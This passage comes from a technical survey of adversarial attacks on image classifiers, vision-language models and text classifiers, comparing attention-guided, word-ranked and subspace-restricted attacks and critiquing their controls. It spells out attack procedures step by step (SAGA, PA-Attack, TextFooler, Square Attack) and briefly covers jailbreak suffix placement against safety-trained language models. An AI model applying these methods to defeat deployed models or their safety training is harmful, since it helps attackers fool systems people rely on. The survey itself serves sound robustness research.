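The evidence is weaker in Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*. Their attack takes a class activation map from a small reference model and allows changes only where the map is not zero. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for perturbations that reduce both the target model's confidence in the correct class and the L2 norm of the change. After 10,000 queries per image, neither target model classified any of the 2,000 test images correctly. This high success rate is not surprising, because the attack limits perturbations only to the valid range of pixel values. They tested the map's effect on just one randomly picked image, where the search with the map left less noise than the search without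 it.

The choice of regions can improve an attack even without information about what the model attends to. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) changes superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels, instead of the rectangles that black-box attacks usually change. Its success rates were an average of 2.10% higher than those of existing attacks, although it also used a different search method.

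In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used attention weights to attack vision transformers. Their white-box attack picks the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, summed over all heads and tokens, and changes it with no limit on strength. An extra loss term increases the attention the patch receives. Changing one of 196 patches left a small transformer, DeiT-S, 16 percentage points less accurate than a ResNet-50. Under ordinary PGD with a tiny budget, the transformer had been about 19 points more accurate. For the ResNets, they chose patches by saliency map, the strongest of the selection rules they tried, which included random choice.

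*Give Me Your Attention* (2022) found that the extra loss term did worse than losses on the query–key products before the exponential. This is probably because the slope of an attention weight with respect to its own score is $a_i(1-a_i)$, which is close to zero for a patch that starts with little attention. With the better losses, a patch covering 0.17% of the image reduced the accuracy of one large transformer to 1.9%.

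### Stage-wise region sequencing

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, try to make such models describe an image as something else, for example two giraffes in a zoo. Their attack, SAGA, never queries the target while building the perturbation. It relies on three versions of CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar internal representations:

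1. Ask Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, to describe the image, and record how much attention its words pay to each of 24 by 24 patches.
2. Divide the attack into ten stages. At stage $n$, take the $n/10$ of the patches with the most attention and choose up to three regions from them, with little overlap where possible.
3. Spend ten of the 300 gradient steps on each region. Each step picks a random crop within the region and makes it more similar to the target text in the CLIP models.
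4. After every step, clip the perturbation to an L-infinity budget of 16/255.

SAGA searches a larger region at each stage and the whole image at the last, so it sets an order of search rather than a fixed mask. Each step changes a pixel by at most 1/255, so ten steps on one region cannot use up a pixel's perturbation budget.

Kwak and colleagues tested 1,000 images on 14 models and counted an attack as successful if a judge model scored the similarity between the target text and the caption above 0.5. SAGA had the highest success rate on all 14 models. It averaged 47%, compared with 41% for FOA-Attack and 39% for M-Attack, both of which crop random parts of the whole image. SAGA beat the better of these two by 14 percentage points on Grok 4 Fast, 10 on Gemini 3 Pro, 3 on GPT-5.6 Luna and 1 on Qwen3-VL-235B. Two attacks that do not localise their updates never exceeded 7%. One of them, X-Transfer,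 was evidently not a matched baseline, because it changed pixels by an average of 0.20 when the budget allowed at most 0.063.

The success rates depend heavily on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, SAGA's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 49% to 26% and M-Attack's from 36% to 19%. SAGA still had the highest success rate on all five models that Kwak and colleagues rejudged. In a smaller test with 100 questions about images, SAGA reduced average accuracy from 71% to 44%, while M-Attack reduced it to 47%.

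To test the attention map, Kwak and colleagues kept the same schedule but placed the regions either at random or where attention was lowest. The table shows the success rates.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 36% | 42% |
| SAGA's schedule, low-attention regions | 46.2% | 43% |
| SAGA's schedule, random regions | 47.2% | 45% |
| SAGA's schedule, high-attention regions | 49% | 47% |

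On Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing regions at random gave 11 of the 13 percentage points that SAGA gained over M-Attack, and choosing the regions with the least attention gave 10. SAGA's remaining advantage of about two points over random regions may be real, since the ranking is the same on both targets, but it amounts to about 18 images in 1,000. The two targets also aren't independent tests, because the attack builds its images without reference to the target.

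In another test, Kwak and colleagues used the same high-attention regions in different orders. Averaged over four targets, success was 49% in the original order, 43% when the attack cycled through the regions one step at a time, 41% in random order and 40% in reverse. The order mattered most on Qwen3-VL-235B, where success was 63% in the original order and 46–51% in the others. It made little or no difference on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so neither the map nor the order explains most of the gain there. The gain must come from something that all these versions share, perhaps the size of the crops or the repeated steps within one region.

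On the three targets where order mattered, the reason could be the size of the regions instead of attention, because the original schedule also goes from small regions to large ones. Testing random regions that grew in the same way would separate the two explanations, but Kwak and colleagues did not do this on those targets.

### Predicting where attention goes next

Kwak and colleagues justify the order with an argument about how attention moves. Suppose a region $H$ holds a share $m_H$ of the attention, and perturbing it lowers that share by $\Delta$. If the query–key products outside $H$ stay the same, the weights must still add up to 1, so every other patch's attention grows by the same factor:

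$$a_i' = a_i\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{1 - m_H}\right)$$

Patches that already had more attention gain more in absolute terms, so the attack moves on to the regions that ranked next in the original map.

In their measurements, the top 10% of patches held about 39% of the attention before the attack and 20% afterwards. The formula predicts that attention rises by about 32% in every other patch. It rose by 43% on average in the next 10% of patches and by 28% in the remaining 80%, so the prediction was roughly right. About three quarters of the attention the top patches lost went to that remaining 80%, because there are so many of them.

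The formula leaves the original ranking unchanged, since it multiplies all the other weights by the same factor. It also doesn't imply that the patch with the most attention is the best one to attack next. Recomputing the map at every stage raised average success on nine targets only from 47% to 48% and quadrupled the running time from 81 to 324 seconds per image, which suggests that tracking attention closely isn't important.

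SAGA's perturbations were also fainter. The average pixel change was 43% of the budget, compared with 51% for M-Attack, and a standard measure of perceptual difference was 14% lower than for the best baseline. The comparison with random regions covered only success rates, so it is unclear whether the map helped make the perturbations fainter.

### PA-Attack

In *PA-Attack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) use attention as weights. They assume that the attacker knows the vision encoder, which turns an image into tokens for the language model, but not the language model. This is realistic for many open systems because they share a few public encoders. The attacker tries to change the tokens so much that the language model fails at any task involving the image.

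It pushes each token $v_j'$ of the altered image away from the original token $v_j$ and towards a prototype $p_j$. The prototypes are averages over clusters of other images' tokens, and the attack uses the one least like the original image. Each gradient step increases

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j w_j\big[-\cos(v_j, v_j') + \cos(v_j', p_j)\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of patches and the weights $w_j$ come from the class token's attention in a middle layer. After 50 steps, the attack recomputes the weights on the altered image and takes 100 more steps. (The published loss has an extra minus sign. Combined with the published update, it would pull the tokens back towards the original, so this must be a misprint.)

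The weights are proportional to $e^{20a_j}$, where $a_j$ is patch $j$'s share of the attention. A patch with 1% of the attention counts 1.2 times as much as one with none, while a patch with 10% counts 7.4 times as much. With 256 patches, the average share is 0.4%, so the weighting is mild unless attention is very concentrated. Weighting the tokens doesn't shrink the search space, although Mei and colleagues argue that treating all tokens equally enlarges it. Every pixel may still change by the full budget, and because the encoder mixes information between patches, a pixel in one patch can affect the tokens of other patches.

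The attacks were tested on three models performing captioning, question answering and a check for hallucinated objects, with 500 samples per task. The table shows how much each attack reduced the models' scores, averaged over five datasets. VEAttack, the strongest baseline on average, treats all tokens equally.

| Model | VEAttack, 2/255 | PA-Attack, 2/255 | VEAttack, 4/255 | PA-Attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
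| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.2% | 77.1% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 67.1% | 77.3% | 72.4% | 79.8% |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 52.3% | 63.4% | 61.5% | 66.4% |

VEAttack took 100 steps here and PA-Attack took 150. An experiment that removes parts of the attack shows how much the extra steps contribute. It used LLaVA-1.5-7B with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Its 100-step baseline matches VEAttack's results. COCO and Flickr30k test captioning, while TextVQA and VQAv2 test question answering.

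| Parts of the attack | Steps | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 72.8% | 48.4% |
| Attention weights | 100 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 50.9% |
| Prototype | 100 | 95.5% | 94.8% | 76.3% | 52.2% |
| Prototype and weights | 100 | 95.3% | 94.7% | 76.6% | 54.2% |
| Baseline | 150 | 94.8% | 93.7% | 77.9% | 48.8% |
| Prototype and weights | 150 | 96.2% | 95.5% | 81.1% | 54.4% |
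| Prototype and refreshed weights | 150 | 96.5% | 95.7% | 86.3% | 56.4% |

Across the four datasets, the attention weights add an average of 0.7 points to the baseline and 0.5 points to the version with prototypes. Prototypes add 3 points, and 50 more steps add 2. Changing how the attack builds its prototypes can move the average by more than 3 points, so a half-point effect is hard to distinguish from noise.

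Refreshing the weights looks more useful, adding about 2 points on average and 5 on TextVQA. SAGA gained less from recomputing its map, possibly because that map comes from a model that is neither the target nor a source of gradients, whereas PA-Attack takes its weights from the encoder under attack. But changing the objective midway might help even with random new weights, by moving the optimiser off a plateau. Mei and colleagues did not try random weights at either stage.

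With equal numbers of steps, the full PA-Attack beats the VEAttack baseline by about 5 points on the four datasets. The lead was similar on two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, where PA-Attack reduced scores by an average of 38% and VEAttack by 33%. In that test, each attack used 300 steps and a budget of 8/255.

### Does the model attend to the places where changes do most damage?

For a single attention head, there is a good reason to expect so. The head's output is $y = \sum_i a_i u_i$, where $u_i$ is the information it takes from patch $i$. A small change to that patch alters $u_i$ and its query–key score $z_i$, and the output changes by

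$$dy = a_i\big[du_i + (u_i - y)\,dz_i\big]$$

The whole effect is proportional to $a_i$, so small changes in a patch with a small $a_i$ hardly affect the head's output. However, the patch can still affect the full network's output through other heads and layers. Larger changes can also raise $a_i$ itself, which is the aim of patch attacks on transformers.

Another weakness of heat maps is that they can miss parts of an image that contribute little to the current output but are sensitive to change. In a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, a black pixel with $x_i = 0$ contributes nothing, yet brightening it changes the output at the rate $w_i$. Grad-CAM multiplies activations by gradients, so it is closer to measuring contribution than sensitivity.

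Mei and colleagues deleted tokens and found that models performed better when given only the most-attended tokens than when given only random ones. This is a proper random control for deletion, and it shows that the attended tokens carry useful information. It doesn't show that small perturbations do the most damage on those tokens.

Kwak and colleagues measured sensitivity more directly. They paired 10 images with 5 target texts, took one gradient step inside each of 20 random crops per pair, and compared the change in loss with the crop's average attention. The correlation was positive in most layers of three models. It might partly reflect position, since the main subject of a photograph is often near the centre. A mask that favours the centre would be a useful extra control. Still, using a layer with a weaker correlation lowered the attack's success rate from 63% to 58% on Qwen3-VL-235B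 and from 41% to 36% on GPT-5 mini, so the map probably matters more on these targets than it did in the test with random regions.

Maps might also improve transfer by directing the perturbation at features that several models share. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) cites earlier work in which saliency-guided perturbations transferred better, and reports that its own framework raised attack success by 1.4% on average. But it uses attack success to judge how well a map explains a model, which assumes that the most important parts of an image are also the most vulnerable.

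The studies differ in which controls they ran and in what improved:

| Study | Random control | Gradient-based control | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | No, only the area outside the mask | No | Invisibility and query count |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | Visible noise, on one image |
| Fu and colleagues | Yes, random patches | Yes, a saliency map | Success, with a visible patch |
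| Kwak and colleagues | Yes, random regions | No | Transfer and invisibility |
| Mei and colleagues | Only for deleting tokens | No | Success against a known encoder |

A gradient-based control would have taken very little extra work for the two 2026 attacks. Both already compute a gradient at every step, so they could rank regions by its size without extracting an attention map.

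## Choosing which words or tokens to change in text

Attacks on text usually replace words with substitutes from an approved list, so the search space is a finite set of texts. Its size depends on how many positions the attacker may change and how many substitutes each position has.

If each word in a 20-word sentence has 50 possible substitutes, there are 20 × 50 = 1,000 ways to change one word. The sentence has 190 pairs of positions, so there are 190 × 50² = 475,000 ways to change two. Restricting the attack to five positions chosen in advance reduces these counts to 250 and 25,000. If the attacker can change any number of words, there are about 10³⁴ possible texts using all 20 positions and 345 million using five.

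Choosing the positions at random beforehand makes an attack more likely to fail when it needs to change more words. In a 20-word sentence, five random positions include the only word that can flip the model's answer 25% of the time, but if the attack needs a particular pair of words, they include both only 5% of the time.

### Ranking words by deletion

TextFooler, an attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), set the usual pattern for choosing words. It deletes each word $w_i$ from the text $X$ in turn and records how far the model's confidence $F_y$ in the original label $y$ falls:

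$$I(w_i) = F_y(X) - F_y(X \setminus w_i)$$

If deleting the word changes the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. (*BufferSearch* (2023) prints this extra term with its sign reversed. With two classes, the two terms would then cancel, and the most important words would score zero.) The attack goes through the words in ranked order, tries every substitute for each one and keeps the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most. It stops when the label changes.

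In the example, ranking the words takes 20 queries and changing each word takes 50 more, so the attack needs at most 1,020. A greedy search without a ranking tests all 1,000 single changes, keeps the best, tests the 950 that remain and so on, which can take 10,500 queries. The ranked attack never revisits a word, so it tests at most 1,000 of the roughly 10³⁴ possible texts. Without that restriction, the ranking would only reweight the search.

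The order in which an attack changes words can make a large difference. In a test on sentence pairs, *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) reduced a classifier's accuracy to 7.9% by starting with the most important words. Accuracy was 20.2% with a random order and 27.2% when the attack started with the least important words. The attack also changed fewer words when it started with the most important ones.

### Search algorithms need the same search space

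A new attack often comes with a new list of substitutes or a new filter for keeping the meaning intact, which makes it hard to tell whether the search algorithm improved the results. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) separated the algorithm's effect by running the same algorithms in three search spaces. One space took substitutes from word vectors, which place similar words close together, and the other two used the lexical databases HowNet and WordNet. Each space had its own similarity filters. The table gives success rates against BERT, a language model trained here to classify Yelp reviews, with average queries per success in brackets.

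| Search algorithm | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Greedy, no ranking | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

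Beam search keeps the eight most promising texts at each step, while particle swarm optimisation repeatedly changes and mixes a population of 60.

Switching from word vectors to HowNet raised the success rate of deletion ranking by 58 percentage points. Within any one search space, the best and worst algorithms were at most 24 points apart. Even changing words in random order with HowNet beat the most thorough search over word vectors. Researchers who loosen the filters while introducing an algorithm can easily credit the algorithm with the filters' effect. Yoo and colleagues point out that TextFooler's comparison with an earlier genetic algorithm used different filters for the two attacks.

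With the search space held constant, the wider searches succeeded more often but needed many more queries. On long reviews, deletion ranking did better under tight query limits, but the wider searches overtook it as the limit rose. Attacks in image subspaces involve the same trade-off.

Deletion ranking matters most when the attacker can change only a few words. Across the 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, its success rate was an average of only 3.7 points higher than that of a random order, and in seven of them the difference was less than one point. These attacks could change as many words as the filters allowed, so a random order eventually reached the important ones. In TextFooler's own test, where the share of changed words was fixed, choosing words at random left the model's accuracy more than 45% higher than deletion ranking did.

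Ranking can use more queries than it saves on short texts. On a dataset of short sentence pairs, with substitutes from word vectors, deletion ranking used 22 queries per success against BERT, while the greedy search without ranking used seven. The filters probably left so few substitutes that trying all of them took fewer queries than deleting each word.

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) question whether these benchmarks can distinguish good algorithms. They found that simple heuristics, which choose similar words without querying the target, achieved substantial success with about a tenth of the queries. More elaborate optimisation did not improve results under the usual filters. They concluded that the tasks were too easy and the filters too strict.

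### Ranking with fewer queries

Deletion ranking takes one query per word, so a 200-word review needs 200 queries before the attack tries its first substitute. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) replaces the deletions with two other scores.

The first score is the attention that a separate model pays to each word. The attacker trains this model on a different dataset, for example on Yelp reviews to attack a classifier of film reviews, so it costs no queries to the target. The second score estimates how much damage a word's substitutes can do. To avoid testing all of them, the attack groups similar ones:

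1. Insert each substitute into the text and turn the result into a vector with a sentence encoder.
2. Draw five random planes through the origin and record which side of each plane the vector lies on. This gives a five-bit code, so there are at most 32 groups.
3. Repeat the grouping with 15 sets of planes and keep the one that produces the fewest groups.
4. Submit one random text from each group and take the largest drop in confidence as the word's score.

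Two vectors 10 degrees apart get the same code about 75% of the time. The method assumes that texts with similar vectors affect the target similarly, which is slightly awkward because the attack looks for exceptions. But the attack uses the groups only to rank words. After multiplying the two scores and sorting the words, it tries every substitute for each word it changes.

Maheshwary and colleagues report that their attack uses 75% fewer queries on average than earlier attacks, with a drop in success rate of less than 2%. That average includes comparisons with population-based attacks, which use tens of thousands of queries. Their attack used 12% to 39% fewer queries than TextFooler and 62% to 74% fewer than PWWS, which tests every substitute for every word before it starts changing the text. Each comparison used the older attack's search space.

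They also tested each score separately against BERT. The table shows success rates, with average queries in brackets.

| Ranking | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5% (508) | 87.3% (306) | 88.8% (60) |
| Attention only | 94.0% (851) | 91.0% (550) | 92.4% (121) |
| Substitute scores only | 95.3% (695) | 90.2% (475) | 94.3% (100) |
| Both | 96.4% (563) | 92.6% (366) | 95.1% (66) |

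Adding attention to the substitute scores raised success by about 1 to 2 points and cut queries by 19% to 34%, which is better evidence for attention than most of the image studies provide. Compared with a random order, the full ranking used slightly more queries but raised success by 5 to 6 points and changed far fewer words, for instance 7.5% of each film review instead of 13.3%.

Ranking words by attention alone needs no queries to the target model, and the attack changed fewer words with this ranking than in random order, yet it used 68% more queries than random order on film reviews. Attention may favour words with many synonyms, which would take more queries to try, or this version of the attack may have differed from its description.

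Attention also looks weak on its own in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a method for detecting altered text. An attention-based ranking was notably worse than a gradient-based one at locating the words that word-level attacks had changed.

Deleting whole passages before single words also saves queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) splits a text into parts, keeps the part whose removal lowers the model's confidence most, and splits that part again. Once a part contains no more than 10% of the text, the method deletes its words one at a time. If each split is into thirds, it finds the first word to change in a 200-word review in about 16 queries.

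The saving over a whole attack is much smaller, probably because the attack must search again for each further word. Belde and colleagues report up to 26% fewer queries, but their example, a fall from 484 to 362, is a comparison with an older method that repeatedly halves the text. The standard method, word-by-word deletion, needed 425 queries in the same test, so the saving over it was 15%. On film reviews, the best version for each of six models saved between 3% and 28%, with similar or higher success rates. The saving on Llama 3, the newest of the six, was near the bottom of that range.

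### Learning the positions during the attack

All these methods first choose the order in which to change words, then follow it. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* that computing positions in advance "severely limits the search space". They use Bayesian optimisation, as Shukla and colleagues did for images, to learn which positions matter while testing substitutes.

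Its statistical model measures the similarity of two texts $s$ and $s'$ by

$$K(s,s') = \sigma^2 \prod_i \exp\left(-\frac{\mathbf{1}[w_i \neq w_i']}{\beta_i}\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the texts differ at position $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma^2$ sets the overall scale. The attack fits each $\beta_i$ to the results of its past queries. With $\beta_i = 10$, a different word at position $i$ multiplies the similarity by 0.90, so the model predicts almost the same score. With $\beta_i = 0.5$, the factor is 0.14, which marks the position as important.

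For long texts, the attack searches one block of neighbouring words at a time, starting with the block whose deletion has the greatest effect. It can return to earlier blocks and change the same word again. After it succeeds, it looks for a solution that changes fewer words.

Lee and colleagues compared their attack with Maheshwary and colleagues' method on film and Yelp reviews, using the same three sources of substitutes for both. Their attack succeeded more often in all six comparisons, by 1 to 6 points, and used 27% to 46% fewer queries. Of 500 news texts, their attack fooled BERT on 363 and PWWS fooled it on 267. On the 262 texts where both succeeded, Lee and colleagues' attack needed 154 queries on average and PWWS needed 311.

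Here the attack that could reach more texts also used fewer queries. One likely reason is that each of its queries tests a possible adversarial example while also providing information about the positions. A deletion query provides only information about the positions, since a text with a missing word isn't an allowed result. The two attacks also search differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from not fixing the positions in advance.

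When the model returns only a label, attacks that follow different paths tend to fail on different texts. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, ran three such attacks in sequence within a shared limit of 1,000 queries. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language model, the sequence succeeded on 42.0% of short film reviews, compared with 37.5% for the best single attack. On questions from Yahoo, the rates were 56.5% and 55.8%. Another sequence reached 49.5% on these questions, although it began with the attack that had reached 55.8% alone. That should be impossible if both tests used the same rules, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

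### Substitutes from a model's own layers

Attackers can also narrow the choice of substitutes. *Adversarial Lens* (Dhole, 2025) takes them from the intermediate layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A small trained probe converts each layer's output into a predicted token, and the attack replaces one token of the text with one of these predictions. Each position therefore has at most one substitute per layer. The paper describes the method as attention-based, but the method doesn't use attention weights to choose which token to replace.

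The same Llama model then judged argument quality on 75 test examples. With a few worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.34, or about six test examples. After fine-tuning, it fell from 0.60 to 0.57, or about two. In a wider test of 36 combinations of layer and position, single replacements gave accuracies between 0.37 and 0.48, and eight combinations raised accuracy above its original level. Without random tokens or ordinary synonyms for comparison, it is unclear whether the layers supply especially harmful substitutes.

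The replacements also sometimes damaged the grammar. A second version avoids this by having the model rewrite everything after the new token, but Dhole notes that this may change the text's meaning. If the argument itself becomes better or worse, a different judgement may be correct, and the measured loss of accuracy would overstate the attack's success.

### Token positions in safety-trained language models

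The position of added text also affects tests of whether it can make a safety-trained language model comply with requests it should refuse. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found that fixing the position in advance lowered the measured success rate by up to 16 percentage points when the search had full access to the model under test. No single position was best for all five models. Part of the difference may come from having a second chance to succeed.

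Defences can also depend on where text is added. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained models, mostly classifiers such as spam filters, to resist adversarial text added in one place. Larger models kept most of their resistance when the text was moved slightly, but no model reliably resisted it when it was moved far away.

*AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) guides the search with an attention term in the objective, which raised the average success rate on seven models from 64.3% to 70.6%. The search space stays the same size, because the same positions and vocabulary remain available.

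## Restricted and unrestricted attacks compared on equal terms

Most published comparisons change more than the search space. A new restriction often comes with a new step size, stopping rule or source of information, and any of these could explain the gain. Cinà and colleagues make the same complaint about white-box attacks, that each new method beats its predecessors but with a different setup, settings and number of calls to the model.

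### What a fair test needs

Ideally, the restricted and unrestricted attacks differ only in where they may search. They need the same access to the target, the same perturbation budget and the same query limit. That limit should include any queries used for preparation. PSBA, for example, uses at least 40,000 queries to choose its pattern size. If one attack has a reference model, the other should have it too.

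Both attacks also need equally careful tuning. Lord and colleagues cut the median query count of P-RGF, a full-space attack, from 128 to 48 on one network by changing the attack's settings, a larger gain than many of those credited to restriction.

A third attack, in a random subspace of the same dimension as the chosen one, separates the effect of the number of dimensions from that of their directions. If the random subspace also beats the full space, fewer dimensions help in themselves. If only the chosen subspace does, its directions must be better than average. In tests by Yan, by Wang, and by Li, Ji and their colleagues, random subspaces gave no advantage, as the theory of gradient estimation predicts.

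The test must also run long enough to show whether the restricted attack stalls. A success rate at a single query limit cannot show this. Distortion helps because it can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) relies on AttackBench's distortion-based scores for a similar reason. AttackBench also limits the total number of forward and backward passes through the model.

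### Low frequencies against other frequencies

Sharma and colleagues came closest to this design. They ran the momentum iterative method, a version of PGD that accumulates gradients from earlier steps, both in the full space and with four kinds of mask on the cosine frequencies of a 299 by 299 perturbation. The masks kept the lowest frequencies, the highest, a middle band or a random selection. They tested each kind at four sizes, from 73% of the components down to 1%, and all four kinds kept the same number of components at each size.

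The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every setting. Random selection is a reasonable substitute for a random subspace, so the advantage of low frequencies can't come from the smaller search space alone.

The low-frequency attack also beat the full-space attack on some targets but not on others. The researchers attacked NASNet, an undefended ImageNet classifier, and a defended network that had been adversarially trained. They tested the defended network alone and behind preprocessors from the four best defences in a 2017 competition. These preprocessors altered each image before classification, for example by removing noise or resizing it at random. The table compares the low-frequency attack with the full-space attack.

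| Target | Untargeted, 1 step | Untargeted, 10 steps | Targeted, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, white-box | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Adversarially trained, white-box | Better | About the same | Better |
| Adversarially trained, with preprocessor | Better | Better | Better |
| Defended, transfer from other models | Better | Better | Neither works |

In the tests with preprocessors, the attacker computed gradients without the preprocessor, so the attacks were partly transfer attacks. The competition's winning defence, a trained denoiser, gave no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations. Low frequencies did not help transfer between undefended models.

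The low-frequency attack fooled the defended network about as often as the undefended one, while the full-space attack did much worse on the defended network. Sharma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training had mostly reduced the network's vulnerability outside the low frequencies. Measurements in *BlackboxBench* suggest another explanation, that a low-frequency subspace may be better aligned with a defended model's gradient. Ordinary ImageNet models had little gradient at very low frequencies, while adversarially trained models had most of theirs at frequencies that had little effect on ordinary models.

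Ten steps is also a short run. In the white-box tests, the full-space attack did worse on targeted attacks because the optimisation failed, and more steps or restarts might have closed the gap.

On CIFAR-10, restricting the search space only lowered the attack's success rate. With a budget of 8/255, the white-box attack on an adversarially trained network succeeded on 54.6% of images in the full space, 46.4% with 16 frequencies along each side and 26.5% with four. These rates probably include the 12.9% of images that the network already misclassified. Sharma and colleagues argue that 32 by 32 images are too small to contain a rich range of frequencies.

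### Reduced versions of HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT

Garcia, Chen and colleagues, in *Less is More* (2023), tested restriction on attackers who see only labels. They made HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT search for small patterns and enlarged these by bilinear interpolation. Each attack had 25,000 queries per image and an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. They summarised each attack by the area under its curve of success against queries, which rewards early successes. The areas appear to be scaled so that the best attack in the comparison, RayS, scores 1. These are the results for HopSkipJump:

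| Target | Full space | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.95 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.72 | – | – |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.83 | – | – | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 0.34 | – | – | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Restriction helped most on the adversarially trained models, as in Sharma and colleagues' tests. But the two studies' results differ for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Halving the resolution in each direction raised HopSkipJump's score by a third, while keeping half the frequencies in each direction lowered the white-box success rate by 8 percentage points. This is probably because restriction leaves both kinds of attacker with fewer possible perturbations, but only the label-only attacker needs fewer queries as a result,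 since a white-box attacker can compute the gradient directly.

Much of HopSkipJump's gain on that network came from speed. In a separate test with 40,000 queries, the full-space attack succeeded on 27.2% of images and the 16 × 16 version on 29.8%.

In that test, attacks also succeeded less often when they searched at lower resolution. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the full-space attack succeeded on every image, while success fell to 98% with 16 × 16 patterns, 83% with 8 × 8 and 47% with 4 × 4. A 4 × 4 colour pattern has only 48 adjustable numbers, so it cannot hold finer detail however many queries the attack makes.

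Garcia and colleagues therefore built a version that starts with a small pattern and enlarges it. At each stage, it fits a linear model that predicts the target's outputs from the queries already made. When the fit becomes much worse, it doubles the pattern's width and height. This version scored 0.91 on ordinary CIFAR-10, far better than fixed 4 × 4 patterns. On every target, the best fixed size did at least slightly better, but the attacker doesn't need to know that size beforehand to use the widening version.

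Sign-OPT benefited less from restriction. Limiting it to 16 × 16 patterns lowered its score on ordinary CIFAR-10 from 0.51 to 0.23, and no pattern size noticeably improved its score of 0.14 on ordinary ImageNet. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, which measured L2 distortion, Sign-OPT gained more than HopSkipJump on most targets, so the benefit of a restriction may depend on the attack and the norm.

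Garcia and colleagues emphasise that reduced attacks produce images closer to natural ones. Their main evidence is FID, which measures how much two sets of images differ in a network's internal features. On ordinary ImageNet, 16 × 16 patterns cut the FID between altered and original images from 1.99 to 0.41. But LPIPS, which compares each altered image with its own original, rose from 0.51 to 0.77, so the changes were probably more noticeable.

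They dismiss this increase because it is about as large as the standard deviation across images. It should instead be compared with the uncertainty in each average, which is only about 0.02 with about 200 images.

They didn't test random subspaces, so their results can't separate the effect of fewer dimensions from the effect of smoothness.

### Square Attack

RayS, which doesn't use a fixed subspace, beat every version of HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT in these tests. It changes every colour value by the same amount and searches for which values to raise and which to lower, flipping the direction of large blocks at first and smaller ones later.

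Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, uses a similar idea with confidence scores. The L-infinity version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each stripe's colour values up or down by the full budget at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the perturbation to plus or minus the full budget across the whole square.
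3. Keep the change if it narrows the gap between the correct class and its closest rival. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

On a 224 by 224 image with 10,000 queries, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink to three. Tiles three pixels wide on a fixed grid would span about a ninth of the dimensions. Squares of that size at arbitrary positions span 98%, so the attack favours smooth patches while still covering most of the space.

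Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this preference by changing the same number of pixels per step in different arrangements. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, all versions succeeded against a ResNet-50 on every image.

| What each step changes | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, independent signs | 401 |
| Scattered pixels, one sign per colour channel | 339 |
| A square, independent signs | 153 |
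| A square, one sign per colour channel | 73 |

Structured steps cut the number of queries by a factor of 5.5 without a fixed subspace. The approach resembles the reweighting that Brunner and colleagues used, but the preference comes from the shape of the patches and needs no reference model.

The starting stripes are smooth in only one direction, but using them instead of a random start lowered the median from 26 queries to 11. Against VGG-16, the full attack's median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. Structure other than low frequencies can also help, as it did with the tiny repeated patches in *You Only Query Once*.

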